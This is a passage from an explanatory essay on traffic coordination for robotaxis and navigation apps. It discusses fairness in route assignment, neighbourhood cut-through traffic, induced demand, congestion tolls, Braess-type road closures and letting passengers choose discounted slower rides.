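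In a simulation of Barcelona, the best routing saved 670 vehicle-hours. Half the groups of travellers had evened out their travel times within 11 days, but 5 percent needed more than 90. The researchers also tried a simpler rule that gives the longer routes to whoever has been luckiest so far. After ten days, it left less than 7 percent of the original inequality in Barcelona, Anaheim and Sioux Falls.

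Taking turns works for commuters, who make the same trip every day. A tourist going from San Antonio's airport to her hotel makes the trip only once, so she can't be given a faster route next time. Hoffmann and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't account for how urgent a trip is on a given day. An extra half-hour on the way to a flight can matter far more than half an hour saved on the way home.

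Passengers can't refuse a slower route during the trip, but they can book with a different company next time. An operator that joined such a scheme alone would probably lose customers, so the government would have to require every operator to take part or pay passengers to accept slower routes. A requirement would let officials influence every autonomous trip every day, a much broader power than California's temporary emergency geofencing. It would also leave out human drivers, who make up nearly all the traffic. The savings found so far seem too small to justify a requirement.

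Operators could delay fewer passengers by sending empty cars on slower routes first. They would lose some time, and the next customer might wait a little longer. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) cites a simulation of San Francisco in which ride-hailing vehicles drove about half their miles without passengers.

### Quiet streets and new traffic

Average journey time doesn't measure how traffic affects people who aren't travelling. Lin, in *Autonomous Navigation*, points to complaints that the app Waze sends many cars through quiet neighbourhoods not meant for heavy traffic. He worries about children who play in these streets and about noise that lowers house values. LMU Magazine describes the same complaint in Los Angeles, where drivers have found routes that once only locals knew. In 2017, navigation apps sent so many cars through the small town of Leonia, New Jersey,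 that residents couldn't get out of their driveways.

Apps that find each driver the fastest route caused these problems, so the problems aren't an argument for leaving routes to individuals. But a planner that counted only travel time could cause the same problems by design, because it would treat an empty residential street as spare capacity. Suppose it saved 500 drivers 20 seconds each by sending them down such a street. The drivers would save less than three hours in total, and the residents would have 500 more cars passing their doors.

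Google's trial reduced this risk by preferring alternatives on similar types of road. In Atlanta it moved traffic from a central highway to many roads mostly around the edge of the area, each taking a smaller increase. The results Google describes cover speed, fuel and emissions, but not noise or pedestrian safety. A planner could also account for noise and pedestrian safety, for example by counting each car on a residential street as a few extra minutes of travel. Residents and their elected council should decide how many minutes, since the operator has no reason to choose a high number.

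Faster roads also attract more traffic. Suppose Pigou's roads carry 1,000 drivers, split evenly. If another 500 people notice that the fast road takes only 30 minutes and start using it, it will take 60 minutes again. The new trips are worth something to the people who make them, but the original drivers lose the time they had saved. Roughgarden and Tardos proved more generally that if a city's traffic doubled, its drivers would spend at least as much total time on the road, even with perfect routing, as the original drivers did with no coordination.

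Cheap robotaxi rides could account for much of the new traffic. London's mayor wants a cap on driverless taxis. This would limit their share of the traffic without changing anyone's route, but it wouldn't stop other drivers from filling the road space.

### Ways to share the roads without assigning routes

Economists usually propose charging drivers for the delay they cause others, which *Pricing Networks with Selfish Routing* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2003) discusses as marginal cost pricing. In Pigou's example, when drivers split evenly between the two roads, each driver on the fast road adds a total of 30 minutes to the others' trips. If everyone values an hour at $20, the toll should be $10. The fast road then takes 30 minutes and costs $10, which drivers consider as bad as an hour on the slow road, so they have no reason to switch and nobody has to assign them to a road.

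The toll alone makes none of the drivers better off, because those who save 30 minutes pay exactly what that time is worth to them. But if 500 of the 1,000 drivers pay $10 each, sharing the $5,000 equally gives everyone $5, which is worth 15 minutes, the full saving from the better routing. Youn and colleagues warn that such tolls may not leave drivers better off unless the money goes back to them.

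People value time differently, and with a toll, those with the least money would take the slow road most often. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) tested tolls in a model of Zurich with 14,178 trips and found that a given toll's effect on efficiency depended on how the researchers compared one group's gains with another's. Choosing the toll is therefore partly a political decision. In *A Cooperative Compliance Control Framework for Socially Optimal Mixed Traffic Routing*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2025) propose a refundable toll to persuade human drivers to follow a planner's routes, though they note that drivers will respond differently. A toll's great advantage over controlling robotaxis is that it can apply to every car.

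A city can also close a street. In 1968 Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road can slow everyone down, because drivers crowd onto it and overload the roads at either end. Roughgarden and Tardos give an example in which a shortcut that takes no time to drive lengthens every journey by a third. Youn and colleagues simulated traffic in Boston and found six road segments whose closure would have shortened the average trip. A closure treats all drivers alike and needs no data about them, but those six segments might be useful to people making trips the simulation didn't include.

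For robotaxis, the gentlest approach is to let the passenger choose. An app could offer a 22-minute ride for $18 or a 26-minute ride for $16. People in a hurry would choose the faster ride, so this handles urgency better than taking turns. Not everyone would have to accept the slower ride. In a small example network, Çolak and colleagues found that drivers who weighted other people's delay a tenth as much as their own achieved almost 40 percent of the possible saving.

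But the operator would pay for the discount, while most of the time saved would go to people in other cars. A company with a small fleet has little reason to offer it, so a city that wanted the benefit would probably have to fund the discount, perhaps from tolls.

Whatever the arrangement, operators should publish the rule their software follows, including the most time it may add to a trip and the streets it avoids. Researchers already know how to include such a limit in the calculation. Antonov and colleagues cite earlier work that restricts how much longer an assigned route may be than the shortest one available. Without a published rule, a passenger couldn't tell a detour that relieves a crowded bridge from one that an advertiser paid for. The car's screen could also show that the route is three minutes longer and why, with a button to decline it. If most passengers declined, the city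 would know that it was offering them too little in return.
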